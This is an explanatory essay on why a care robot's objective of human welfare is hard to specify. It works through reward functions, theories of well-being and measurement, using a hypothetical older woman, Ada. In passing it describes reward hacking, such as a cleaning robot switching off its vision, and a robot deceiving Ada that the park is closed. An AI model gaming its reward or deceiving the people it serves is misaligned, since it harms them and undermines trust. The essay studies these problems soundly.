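# Human welfare as a robot's objective in a changing environment: why it is hard to specify

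## A robot whose task is to keep someone well

A household robot works towards an objective, the outcome its designers built it to bring about or maintain. Most objectives are narrow. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, covers a floor and returns to its charger. A robot that looks after a person needs a wider objective, and the obvious candidate is that person's welfare, or well-being, meaning how well her life goes for her. Specifying an objective means stating it precisely enough for a machine to pursue, and welfare is unusually hard to specify. People disagree about what it consists of. A robot can observe it only through indirect signs, and the person and her surroundings keep changing while the robot acts, partly because of what it does.

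*Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) says that a designer could in principle define a robot's goal as the welfare of everyone in a society, but that this is far harder to evaluate than the robot's own reward. Hardly anyone was seriously proposing such a goal, according to Kuipers. Cloos had proposed something close in *The Utilibot Project* (2005), a paper design for a home robot that would always choose the action that did most for human well-being.

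### Ada and her robot

Ada is 81 and lives alone. She is less steady on her feet than she was, but her mind is fine. The robot in her flat can fetch things, give reminders, open doors and call for help. A factor is any feature of the world that affects someone's welfare, and four recur in Ada's case: her physical safety, medicine taken on time, company, and a say over her own day. There are many others, but these four are enough to make the robot's objective hard to specify.

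The robot itself is realistic. Sorell and Draper, who wrote *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), worked on a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot for people like Ada, who are frail and often alone but fully able to make their own decisions. Care-O-bot could carry objects, learn a person's routine, remind her of appointments, detect a fall and call for help. Sorell and Draper doubted that such an expensive robot was the right way to do all this, and thought a mixture of alarms, sensors and simpler machines was more likely to prevail.

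Their more lasting contribution is a list of six values for the design of such a robot. Two of these, safety and social connectedness, cover Ada's first and third factors. Autonomy, which means setting one's own goals and choosing how to reach them, covers her say over her day. The other three are privacy, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals) and independence (being able to act on one's choices without anybody's permission, help or money). Ada can easily have autonomy without independence, for example when she decides for herself to visit a friend but needs the robot to open a heavy door.

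When these values conflict, Sorell and Draper normally rank autonomy above safety. If an older person would rather risk a week of bruises than sit still or use a walking frame, the robot should let her, and she should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame. But they say a robot should refuse an order to drop its owner over a balcony, if only because it could not tell whether she was in her right mind when she gave it. They also concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. Many families would put safety first, and a designer has to choose which ranking the robot follows.

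### Objectives, states and rewards

The usual way to express an objective so that a robot can compute with it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns from experience which actions work best. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, which covers everything the model represents about the world at that moment, such as where Ada is, whether the tablet box is open, and how much charge the battery has. The robot picks an action. One step later the world is in a new state, and the robot receives a single number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that sets this number for each situation or step.

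The robot tries to make the total large, not just the next number:

G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + R_T

Here R₁ is the next reward and T is the last step. Since an action can have several outcomes, the robot uses an expected total, which it calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. When the charge is low, it must choose between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and going home to recharge. The best choice depends on those two rewards and on how likely the battery is to die.

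Ada's robot can face the same sort of choice. It is eight in the evening, her heart tablet is due, and she is on the telephone to her sister. The robot can interrupt her or wait until she hangs up. Suppose the designers award 10 points if she takes the tablet within the hour and deduct 3 for breaking into a conversation. Suppose also that, going by past evenings, Ada takes the tablet 95 per cent of the time if the robot interrupts and 80 per cent of the time if it waits, because after a long call she sometimes goes straight to bed. Then:

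- Interrupt: 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5
- Wait: 0.80 × 10 = 8

With a deduction of 3 points for interrupting Ada's conversation, the robot waits. If the designers had deducted only 1 point, interrupting would have scored 8.5 and the robot would have interrupted. Its choice changes at a deduction of 1.5 points. No instrument can measure how many points an interruption should lose, so someone has to choose the number, and they may not realize that the choice is important.

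Real reward functions look much like this. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues describe a system that watches a person at a sink through a camera and talks her through washing her hands. It receives a reward of 300 when she finishes and 3 for each new step she completes. Each spoken prompt carries a penalty of 4, 5 or 7, with larger penalties for more detailed prompts. The designers chose these numbers through brief conversations with caregivers, earlier trials and a lot of trial and error, and they described the tuning as unfinished. The system could also call a human caregiver, but when the team computed its behaviour they deliberately set the penalty for a call at 1,000 so that it would never make one. Even if the person then finished washing and the system received its 300, calling would leave it about 700 points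 worse off than doing nothing. This was convenient for a test, but with the same penalty, a robot in Ada's flat would never call for help.

The reward function penalizes prompts because they make people feel less independent, according to *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009), which describes a later version of the system. The penalty is larger when the person seems aware of what she is doing. A reward function can therefore include a concern for something like Ada's say over her own day, but it does so as a penalty weighed against the reward for clean hands.

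Sutton and Barto's chapter calls the assumption behind this the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. Ada's case is a fair test of it, since her safety and her company would have to be measured on the same scale. Some designers score such goals separately first. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, rate each action of a care robot against seven duties, including preventing harm and respecting autonomy. In one of their situations, a reminder scores 0 on autonomy, a warning scores −1 and notifying someone else scores −2. A principle that the designers support with example cases then selects the action, which in this situation is the reminder. A robot that its makers presented in Scientific American similarly uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind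 a patient about a medicine. Separate scores make the conflict between duties easier to see, but the principle still has to determine how much loss of autonomy is justified to prevent a given amount of harm.

### Why a home is a dynamic environment

The can-collecting robot has to track only two battery levels, but a real home is harder for a robot to deal with. Cloos lists the properties that make it hard, using terms from a standard AI textbook, and four of them matter most for Ada.

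A home is only partly observable. Ada's robot can see that a compartment in her tablet box is empty, but not that the tablet is in her cardigan pocket. Boger and colleagues assumed that their camera would put the user's hands in the wrong place a quarter of the time, even with one person at one sink. Cameras also can't see some of what matters, such as whether the user is aware of what she is doing and what sort of prompt she will respond to. The system that Hoey and colleagues describe has to estimate these things, so it assigns probabilities to possible states. For handwashing alone, there were 207,360 possible states, and computing what to do in them took 42 hours.

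A home is also dynamic in the strict sense, meaning that things happen in it that the robot did not cause. The heating fails, Ada catches a cold, or her doctor halves a dose. Things therefore change even if the robot does nothing for a week.

Other people affect what the robot should do. Ada's sister telephones, a neighbour has a key, and a carer comes on Tuesdays and refills the tablet box. If the neighbour has already reminded Ada about her tablet, a second reminder is a nuisance, or a danger if she takes another one. The robot must also know whose wishes count. Sorell and Draper report that Care-O-bot's designers meant it to distinguish its user from her visitors and to give the user's orders more authority.

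Finally, the robot's early actions affect what it can do later. In the telephone call example, with the deduction for interrupting set at 1, interrupting wins by 8.5 to 8. But this changes if each interruption also carries a 10 per cent chance that Ada loses patience and switches the reminders off for the next six days. She takes her tablet 80 per cent of the time with reminders and 50 per cent without them, so each day without reminders loses 3 points in expectation, and six days lose 18. A 10 per cent chance of losing 18 points lowers the value of interrupting by 1.8, to 6.7, so the robot should wait. The objective is the same in both calculations, so the robot's choice depends on how far ahead it looks and how well it predicts Ada's reaction.

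A dynamic environment is one that changes while the robot decides and acts, including in ways the robot did not cause. Cloos did not expect the first Utilibot to cope fully with such an environment. He proposed to start it with a single user in a laboratory that had enough sensors to observe everything relevant, then introduce sensor error and a second person in later versions. Starting this way is sensible engineering, but it leaves out a large part of what makes Ada's case hard.

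### More than doing no damage

A designer might try to avoid specifying welfare by requiring only that the robot do its chores and hurt nobody. The best-known rule like this is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which appeared in his story "Liar!" in 1941 and again, with two further laws, in "Runaround" in 1942 (Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Laws of Robotics*). Under this law, a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".

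The first half of the law, which forbids injuring a person, is easy to satisfy. A robot that never moves from a corner of Ada's flat will not injure her unless she trips over it, but it also won't help her when she is lying on the bathroom floor. Asimov recognised the importance of the second half, which forbids allowing harm through inaction, and imagined robots built without it in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". The second half makes the robot responsible for harms it didn't cause, such as those from a loose rug or a missed dose, so it has to predict them and act in time. Computer scientists have since tried to state the law formally. Cloos kept the idea in plain words, asking that the Utilibot never miss a chance to preserve life by failing to act.

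The second half of the First Law can restrict Ada's freedom. Under Asimov's Second Law, robots must obey human orders unless doing so would conflict with the First. Suppose there is ice on the path and Ada asks the robot to open the front door because she wants to see her friend. If a likely fall counts as harm, the robot must keep the door shut. Under Sorell and Draper's ordering, it would normally open the door, perhaps with a warning about the ice. Neither half of the First Law requires the robot to help Ada have company. A dull, solitary week would not injure her in the usual sense, but a robot that arranged a year of such weeks would not be keeping her well.

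The word "harm" is also hard to specify. According to Cloos, the roboticist Rodney Brooks believed in 2002 that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because nobody could build one perceptive enough to apply such abstract ideas to real situations. Cloos's answer was to replace the idea with measurements a machine could use. The first Utilibot would read its user's vital signs and score them from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal readings, so that a fever of 104°F might score −800. Of Ada's four factors, this score would reflect danger to her body, and missed medicine once it affected her blood pressure. Whether anyone had visited her, or whether she chose her own bedtime, would change the score only if it affected her vital signs.

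### Three questions

A robot may fail Ada because its objective is poorly specified, because it cannot tell how far the objective is met, or because it does not pursue the objective.

Suppose the designers reward the robot only when Ada takes her tablets. The robot nags her all day, and she takes them but is miserable. The objective is wrong, and a more capable robot would only nag more effectively. Sutton and Barto's chapter makes the same point about chess. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. That advice is easy to follow in chess because everybody agrees what winning is.

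Now suppose the objective is right and includes Ada's contentment. The robot records a good day because Ada says she is fine, but she says that to everyone, so the robot cannot easily tell how well it is meeting the objective. Asking more often will not help, because being asked about her mood every ten minutes would make her less content.

Or suppose the robot has the right objective and accurate readings, but pursues the objective badly because it learned its habits in other people's homes and they do not suit Ada's.

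*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents with learning machines along nearly the same lines. A designer may write the wrong objective, may have a sound one that is impractical to check often, or may have the right one and still get bad behaviour because the training data were poor or the robot's model of the world was too crude. The third category is narrower than the question of whether a robot will pursue its objective, which covers any cause of a mismatch between objective and behaviour. The lines between the categories are also blurred. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The paper classes this as a wrong objective, but it could also be called a failure of measurement that the objective rewards.

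Specifying welfare mainly means deciding what to write down and how to check it. Whether a robot then follows its objective is a large, separate subject, which matters here only where an argument depends on it. A robot that faithfully pursues a bad objective may be worse for Ada than one that pursues the same objective badly.

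## What welfare could mean

To write Ada's welfare into an objective, the designers first have to decide what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use the word for whatever is good for a person in itself, rather than as a way of getting something else. Welfare differs from moral goodness. Giving money to charity may be the right thing for Ada to do, whether or not it makes her own life better. Her health is only part of her welfare.

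*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sets out the three kinds of theory of welfare that most philosophers still work with. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

One example illustrates all three. It is nine on a January morning, and the path outside is icy. Ada wants to walk to the park and back by herself. She is always happy on this walk, but she may fall. She asks the robot to open the heavy front door and stay behind.

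### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, from 1789, Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity.

A hedonist designer would have to assign numbers to Ada's pleasure and pain. Suppose the walk would give her 5 points of pleasure and a morning indoors with the radio would give her 2, while a fall would subtract 300 through pain and low spirits over the following months. If the chance of a fall is p, the walk is better when 5 − 300p > 2, or when p is below 1 per cent. At half a per cent the robot opens the door, and at 2 per cent it keeps the door shut. The sum leaves out Ada's wish to go, which would count only through how annoyed she felt if the robot refused.

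Parfit denied that pleasure is one distinctive feeling, since quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no felt quality in common. He described an alternative called preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better for a person than another if she prefers it. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. If Ada fell and the tablets for her pain left her too muddled to talk to her sister, Bentham's version could still favour the tablets, but preference-hedonism would favour them only if she preferred being muddled to being in pain.

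The best-known objection to both versions is that they count only what happens in Ada's mind. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something that people have not manufactured. In 1989 he added a version without the machine, arguing that few of us would wish our children a life of great satisfaction that rested on deceptions they never detected, with friends who only pretended to admire them.

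A home robot could deceive Ada in this way without any electrodes. Suppose it falsely tells her that the park is closed. If she never finds out, and enjoys the radio exactly as much as she would have enjoyed the walk, hedonism implies that she is no worse off.

Hedonists can answer that the intuition against the machine is useful to have. People who constantly aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in reading, games or friendship, so a hedonist should expect us to value such things for their own sake and to recoil from the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as hedonism's best defence and criticises dismissing hedonism after only briefly considering the machine. The defence would explain why Ada hates being lied to. But it gives the robot no reason to avoid a lie she will never discover, unless its designers add a rule against lying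 on the grounds that a robot that calculates case by case will eventually be caught.

### Getting what one wants

Desire theories count what a person wants, including the wish that the hedonist left out. The simplest version counts all of a person's desires. Parfit rejected it by imagining that he meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and that he strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. The version he called the Success Theory therefore counts only a person's desires about her own life. Ada presumably has such a desire not to be deceived, so on this theory the lie about the park harms her even if she never learns of it.

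If the robot goes by what Ada wants at nine o'clock, it should open the door. But she also wants to stay in her own flat, and a broken hip could end that. One could add up all her desires, weighted by their strength, but Parfit gives a counterexample. Someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and never runs out. Each morning's satisfied desire adds to your total, so by this method the person who addicted you has improved your life. Parfit therefore suggests counting only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer not to be an addict, so on this theory the addiction has not improved your life. For Ada, the global question is whether she would rather have a few more years of going out alone, at some risk, or a longer and more careful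 old age.

Her answer may still rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. Informed-desire theories therefore base welfare on what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts, leaving out any supposed facts about what is good for her. Suppose Ada does not know that last night's sleet has frozen, and would put off her walk if she did. A desire theory would not justify the robot in keeping the door shut. According to the encyclopedia, the benefit on such a theory comes from satisfying a desire that someone actually has, and Ada does not yet want to wait. The robot should tell her about the ice and then act on what she wants.

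Knowing the facts does not guarantee sensible desires. John Rawls imagined a person who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on various lawns. In later versions, he is a gifted mathematician who knows exactly what he is giving up. If he still wants this when fully informed, the informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is the best life for him. Some defenders accept this, provided that he really is informed and has no neurosis. Others reply that real people who know the facts never want anything so odd. Parfit found this reply inadequate, because anyone who admits that the grass-counter's preference could be bad for him has already given up the theory. His objection is fair against a theory, but designers of a robot for Ada only need an objective that is right about Ada and people like her, so a rule that fails only for the grass-counter may serve them well enough.

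### Things that are good whether or not one wants them

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bads include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity. Such a list directly rules out the lie about the park, regardless of what Ada wants.

The most fully worked list comes from Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*. It has ten entries:

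- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including attachments to other people
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life by it
- affiliation, which covers living with others and being treated with respect
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
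- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material.

Each entry is a capability, something a person is able to do or be. Nussbaum separates this from functioning, which is actually doing or being it. In an example she takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but the fasting person could eat. She wants governments to secure the capability for most adults and let them choose whether to use it.

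Among the entries on Nussbaum's list, bodily integrity, practical reason and play are reasons for the robot to open the door for Ada's walk, while life and bodily health are reasons to hesitate. Nussbaum denies that the entries can go on a single numerical scale without distortion, or that a large amount of one makes up for the lack of another, so a designer cannot use her list to work out how much of one is worth how much of another. She requires an adequate level of each. A robot could check Ada's life against ten such thresholds, but it could not add the results into one reward of the kind assumed in Sutton and Barto's chapter.

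The emphasis on capability favours the walk, because a robot following it would keep Ada able to go out and let her decide whether to go. Richard Arneson also uses the approach, but he has defended policies that make people take up healthy habits, and his view would give the robot more reason to keep her in. Nussbaum leaves many disputes about dangerous choices, such as risky sports, to politics. She designed the list to state what a just society owes its citizens, and says that it is not a complete account of how well their lives go. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she calls the list open-ended and expects criticism to change it.

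A list theory can count something as good for a person even if she does not care about it. Suppose the robot finds that Ada lacks affiliation and books her into a lunch club. She goes, is bored, and never wants to go again. Critics call list theories elitist because they imply that the club benefits her anyway. One reply is that such a theory could be both elitist and true. Another is the combined view with which Parfit ends his discussion, that knowledge or love is good for a person only if she also strongly wants it, and that pleasure in many other things has no value unless the object is worth enjoying. On this view, the lunch club does not benefit Ada until she comes to like it.

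Another defence in the encyclopedia is that a theory of welfare does not by itself determine what anyone should do. One can believe that the club would be good for Ada and also that nobody may push her into it. This defence is sound for a theory but dangerous for a designer to rely on. A robot whose objective is to increase welfare will act on whatever the list contains, so the designer has to write the rule against pushing separately.

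The three designers would agree on many cases. All three would have the robot spread salt on the path if it can, because this lowers the risk of pain, gives Ada the walk she wants and protects her health without restricting her. They would also have it send for help if she fell. They would disagree when the robot cannot reduce the risk further, or when the easiest way to keep Ada content is to mislead her.

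### What makes up welfare and what only causes it

Ada's friendship with her sister may be part of what makes her life go well, but the telephone they talk on is valuable only for what it brings about. It would lose that value if her sister moved into the flat next door.

An objective that rewards a sign of welfare as if it were welfare itself goes wrong when the sign stops tracking welfare. Suppose the designers want to protect Ada's friendships and give the robot a point for every call she answers. While her sister is the only caller, the points track the friendship fairly well. Then the sister has a stroke and can no longer speak, and a sales firm starts to ring twice a day. The robot now collects more points than ever, whereas a robot that aimed to protect the friendship would arrange visits.

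The designers cannot separate the causes of welfare from its constituents without choosing among the theories. For a hedonist, the friendship and the walk are both only causes, since they matter for the pleasure they produce. The robot may then replace either with anything that produces as much pleasure. A list theorist who counts friendship as a good in itself will not accept a cheerful chatbot as a replacement for a sister. Nussbaum says of play that its contribution is "not merely instrumental but partly constitutive of a worthwhile human life". A robot should therefore not treat Ada's card games only as memory exercise, to be dropped when it finds a better one.

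Designers still have to include the causes of welfare, because a robot can't produce friendship directly. It can only help by doing things like keeping the telephone charged and the door unlocked. These causes belong in the robot's plans and predictions, where it can drop them once they stop working. If its objective treats them as ends in themselves, it will keep maintaining them even after they stop working.

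### A definition for one setting

Philosophers have long argued over the three theories without settling on one. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks the search for a single definition is part of the problem. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?* she argues that people set different thresholds and count different goods depending on who is asking and why. A development economist, a doctor and a close friend each mean something different when they ask how someone is doing. According to the abstract of *Doing Well in the Circumstances* (2013), people even take well-being to consist of different things in different situations. This position is called contextualism.

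Alexandrova would replace the grand theories, for many purposes, with what she calls mid-level theories. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* explains that these describe the welfare of a particular kind of person, such as toddlers, instead of human beings in general. This approach seems well suited to a care robot. Its makers could define welfare for frail older people who live alone and have clear minds, and Ada's four factors would make a reasonable first draft. They would not need to decide whether the definition also fitted toddlers or grass-counters.

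Several philosophers have resisted the general claim. Hawkins (2019) points out that words such as "good", "well" and "fine" are multipurpose, and that their shifting use shows only how flexible they are. *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse* also rejects Alexandrova's account of what "well-being" means. Monists, who take the opposing view, hold that at most one theory of well-being is true. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* reports that some monists infer that a measure of well-being is valid only if it measures what the true theory describes. The designers' draft would then need a philosophical defence after all. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, takes seriously the complaint that the classical theories are too abstract for practical use, but proposes a capabilities-based framework instead of contextualism.

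Designers could avoid the dispute about meaning by calling their definition a working tool and admitting that it may leave out part of Ada's welfare. A reader of Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a post on a philosophy news site, raised a harder question for them by asking what to do when two of these definitions conflict and one has to choose. If asked how to keep Ada well on the icy morning, her doctor might say that she should stay in, and her oldest friend might say that she should go. A machine that only fills a tablet box can use the doctor's definition without running into this conflict. Ada's robot moves between settings all day, because it reminds her about her medicine, keeps her company and opens her front door. A definition made for one of these jobs will help less as the robot takes on more of them.

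### The case against preferences

AI researchers have mostly avoided these disputes by treating preferences as the measure of what is good for people. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the habit to economics, where preference satisfaction serves as a proxy for welfare. Its attraction is that a machine can estimate preferences from choices. A common way to do so assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

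P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that Ada picks option c, E[U(c)] is the expected value of that option to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she goes out on 73 of every 100 frosty mornings. With β set at 1, a robot using this formula would infer that going out on such mornings is worth about 1 unit more to her than staying in.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the practice on several grounds. People make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities, so Ada may go out because she thinks falls happen only to other people. Her choices alone cannot show what she prefers, since a person who consistently chose what she liked least would make the same choices as one with the opposite tastes who chose what she liked best. More fundamentally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that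 people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking of options leaves the reasons out. A silent robot ten paces behind Ada would do no harm if she wants to walk alone because she likes quiet, but it would spoil the walk if she wants to prove that she can still manage. Some of her values may also be impossible to compare, in which case no single number can represent them. And treating rationality as maximising expected utility provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable.

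They would have an AI system follow the standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone affected would help agree on those standards. For Ada's robot, the natural model is a good home carer. This approach partly resembles Alexandrova's local definitions, but it sets rules for the robot's behavior without defining Ada's welfare. A good carer also pays close attention to what her client wants, so Ada's preferences would still be one consideration among others.

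Defenders of preferences can concede most of the points about choices. Their best theory defines welfare by what a person would prefer for her life as a whole if she knew the facts, rather than by what she happens to choose. Ada's informed preferences need not reflect her mistakes about the risk of falling. They can also reflect her reasons, because a preference for managing on her own is different from a preference for quiet. Defenders can add that if something could be good for Ada against her own informed and settled judgement, somebody else would have to say what it is. I find no comparable reply to the point about values that resist comparison, since Ada might know everything and still be unable to rank her independence against her safety. The theory also loses its main practical attraction when it relies on informed preferences, because nobody can observe what a fully informed Ada would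 want, and she may actually want less because she has adapted to her circumstances.

### Ada's daughter

Ada's daughter comes every evening after work to cook and keep her company. The daughter is exhausted. The robot could take over the cooking and set up a video call in place of the visit. Ada would be lonelier, but her daughter would get some sleep.

Nussbaum insists on counting each member of a family separately, and she gives care for elderly relatives as part of the double working day that crushes many women. But counting both people does not tell the robot how to weigh them. Suppose it could score each one's welfare from 0 to 10:

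| | Ada | Daughter | Total | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening visits | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Video calls | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

A robot that maximises total welfare keeps the visits, while one that gives priority to whoever is worse off changes to calls. Both rules are consistent, and the choice between them is a moral one. The table also assumes that a 4 for Ada means the same as a 4 for her daughter, which nobody can confirm by measurement.

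In larger problems, no rule satisfies everything that people tend to ask of it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, collects results of this kind from ethics, and the simplest is due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four premises, each of which holds other things equal:

- **Quality.** There is at least one equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population whose welfare is positive but very low.
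- **Inequality aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
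- **Dominance addition.** Raising the welfare of everyone who exists and adding more people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

Suppose that 100 is very high welfare, that anything from 1 to 3 is very low, and that a thousand people at 100 are a population of the kind the quality premise describes. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people at 1 makes things no worse, by dominance addition. Moving all 1,001,000 people to 2 is at least as good as that, by inequality aversion, provided that the added group is large enough. If a million is too few, we can add more. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. The population at 3 is therefore better than the original thousand at 100. But by the quality premise, the original thousand are at least as good as any population at such a low level, so the four premises contradict one another.

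A formula that gives every population a score must therefore violate at least one of these premises. Adding up welfare violates the quality premise, because enough people at welfare level 3 will have a higher total than a thousand people at level 100. Averaging violates dominance addition, because the million newcomers pull the average down. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, and that learning the function from people would not help if the result still ranked every outcome.

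A formula for Ada's household may still be possible, because the contradiction depends on comparing populations of different sizes, and the robot is not deciding who will exist. With two people, the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way, and adding up their welfare breaks none of the four premises. Eckersley argues, however, that smaller decisions already contain the same tensions, and conjectures that similar contradictions arise among other competing goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. For Ada and her daughter, the main difficulty is still choosing a rule.

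Eckersley's proposed remedy may still suit Ada and her daughter. It lets the objective leave some comparisons open, so the robot can treat one outcome as better than another, worse, equal or not comparable. At least two comparisons have to stay open to escape the contradiction above, because if only one did, the rest of the argument would settle it. When the robot reaches an open comparison, it could ask a person, look for an option that is clearly better, choose at random or do nothing, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Asking seems the obvious course in Ada's flat, but the visits go on until the two women agree, and doing nothing in the meantime favours Ada over her daughter.

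## How a robot could tell how someone is faring

Even if the designers agree on a definition of Ada's welfare, the robot still has to find out whether her life is going well by that definition, using only what it can observe. It can ask her, watch her face, read sensors, or keep track of what she asks it to do. Any such signal should be reliable, meaning it gives similar readings when nothing has changed, and valid, meaning it tracks what it is supposed to measure. A sensor on Ada's front door counts openings reliably, but the count is not a valid measure of how much company she has if most of her visitors are couriers.

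### Asking her

Survey researchers ask about well-being in two main ways. With evaluative questions, they ask a person to judge her life, for example how satisfied she is with it in general. With questions about experienced well-being, they ask how she feels now or felt yesterday. A hedonist designer would want the questions about experience, while a designer who gives weight to Ada's own view of her life would want the evaluative ones.

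The best-known evaluative measure is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, gave about 4,000 American adults this scale and several other questions twice, on average 27 days apart. They measured reliability by the correlation between the two sets of answers, which would be 1 if people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 if their first answers didn't help predict their second.

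| What people rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, five statements | 0.79 |
| Satisfaction with life, one question | 0.67 |
| Happiness yesterday | 0.57 |
| Anxiety yesterday | 0.45 |

The single question took about 12 seconds to answer and the five statements about 80. Lucas and Donnellan found an average reliability of 0.72 for single questions in four national panels, according to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, scores on the five-statement scale had a correlation of 0.66 with scores six years later.

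This is good enough for comparing thousands of people, but it is much less use for following one. Kapteyn and colleagues treat each answer as the truth plus an error:

y = y* + ε

Here y is Ada's answer, y* is her true satisfaction and ε is an error that averages zero. If true satisfaction did not change between the two surveys, a correlation of 0.67 means that a third of the variance in the answers is error. In a British survey that used a scale of 1 to 7, the standard deviation of the answers was 1.27. Together, these figures imply a typical error of about 0.73 points in one answer and about 1.03 in the difference between two. In the same survey, becoming seriously disabled lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points. A robot that asked Ada once before she became disabled and once after could easily miss the drop. For the drop to be twice the typical error, the robot would need about 12 answers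 before and 12 after, which would take two years if it asked monthly. Daily questions would be faster only if the errors were independent, and they won't be if Ada is in the same low mood all week or remembers what she said yesterday.

People probably judge their life as a whole only when asked, and their mood and recent memories may affect the judgement. The order of the questions may matter too. In the American survey, answers about yesterday's happiness behaved more like answers about life satisfaction than like the other reports of feelings. Kapteyn and colleagues suspected this was because the happiness question came straight after one about life satisfaction.

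Asking people about their feelings as they happen relies much less on memory. In ecological momentary assessment, people report their feelings several times a day, often at random moments. Ada's robot could learn this way that she is happier playing cards than watching television, but the frequent questions would be a burden on her. In an alternative, the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and describe how they felt in each. The original version takes 45 to 75 minutes, according to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, so Ada could hardly do it daily.

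The low correlations for yesterday's feelings may partly reflect real changes in how people feel from day to day, rather than bad questions. But a German scale that covers the past four weeks does no better. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* gives its correlation as 0.54 after four to seven weeks. Kapteyn and colleagues found that scales with five or seven options were generally more reliable than yes-or-no questions, and that pleasant and unpleasant feelings varied separately. The robot should therefore ask Ada about both kinds of feeling, with five or seven options for each question, instead of asking her to rate her mood out of ten.

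### When satisfaction recovers

In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2005) used that British survey, which covers the same people every year, to track life satisfaction after a disability. Everyone they counted as disabled was unable to work. People in the milder group could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes, while those in the serious group were unable to do at least one of these things. By comparing people with themselves in other years, they estimated that the milder group initially lost 0.408 points of life satisfaction, and that this loss shrank to 0.062 after three years of disability. For the serious group, the loss shrank from 0.596 to 0.372. The size of the recovery is disputed, and a different statistical analysis of the same survey shows little recovery.

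Suppose Ada breaks her hip and can no longer walk to the park. Her rating of her satisfaction drops from 6 to 5, and two years later it is 6 again. She may have found other things to enjoy, she may now mean "6 for someone who can't go out", or she may have stopped caring about the park. Her rating is the same in each case, and a robot that relied on it alone would conclude that she had lost nothing that mattered.

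The recovery can also be real. Oswald and Powdthavee describe a study by Riis and colleagues, who repeatedly sampled the moods of kidney dialysis patients and found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people. Healthy people did not expect this. A designer who has never been disabled may be a poor judge of how bad Ada's life is after the fall.

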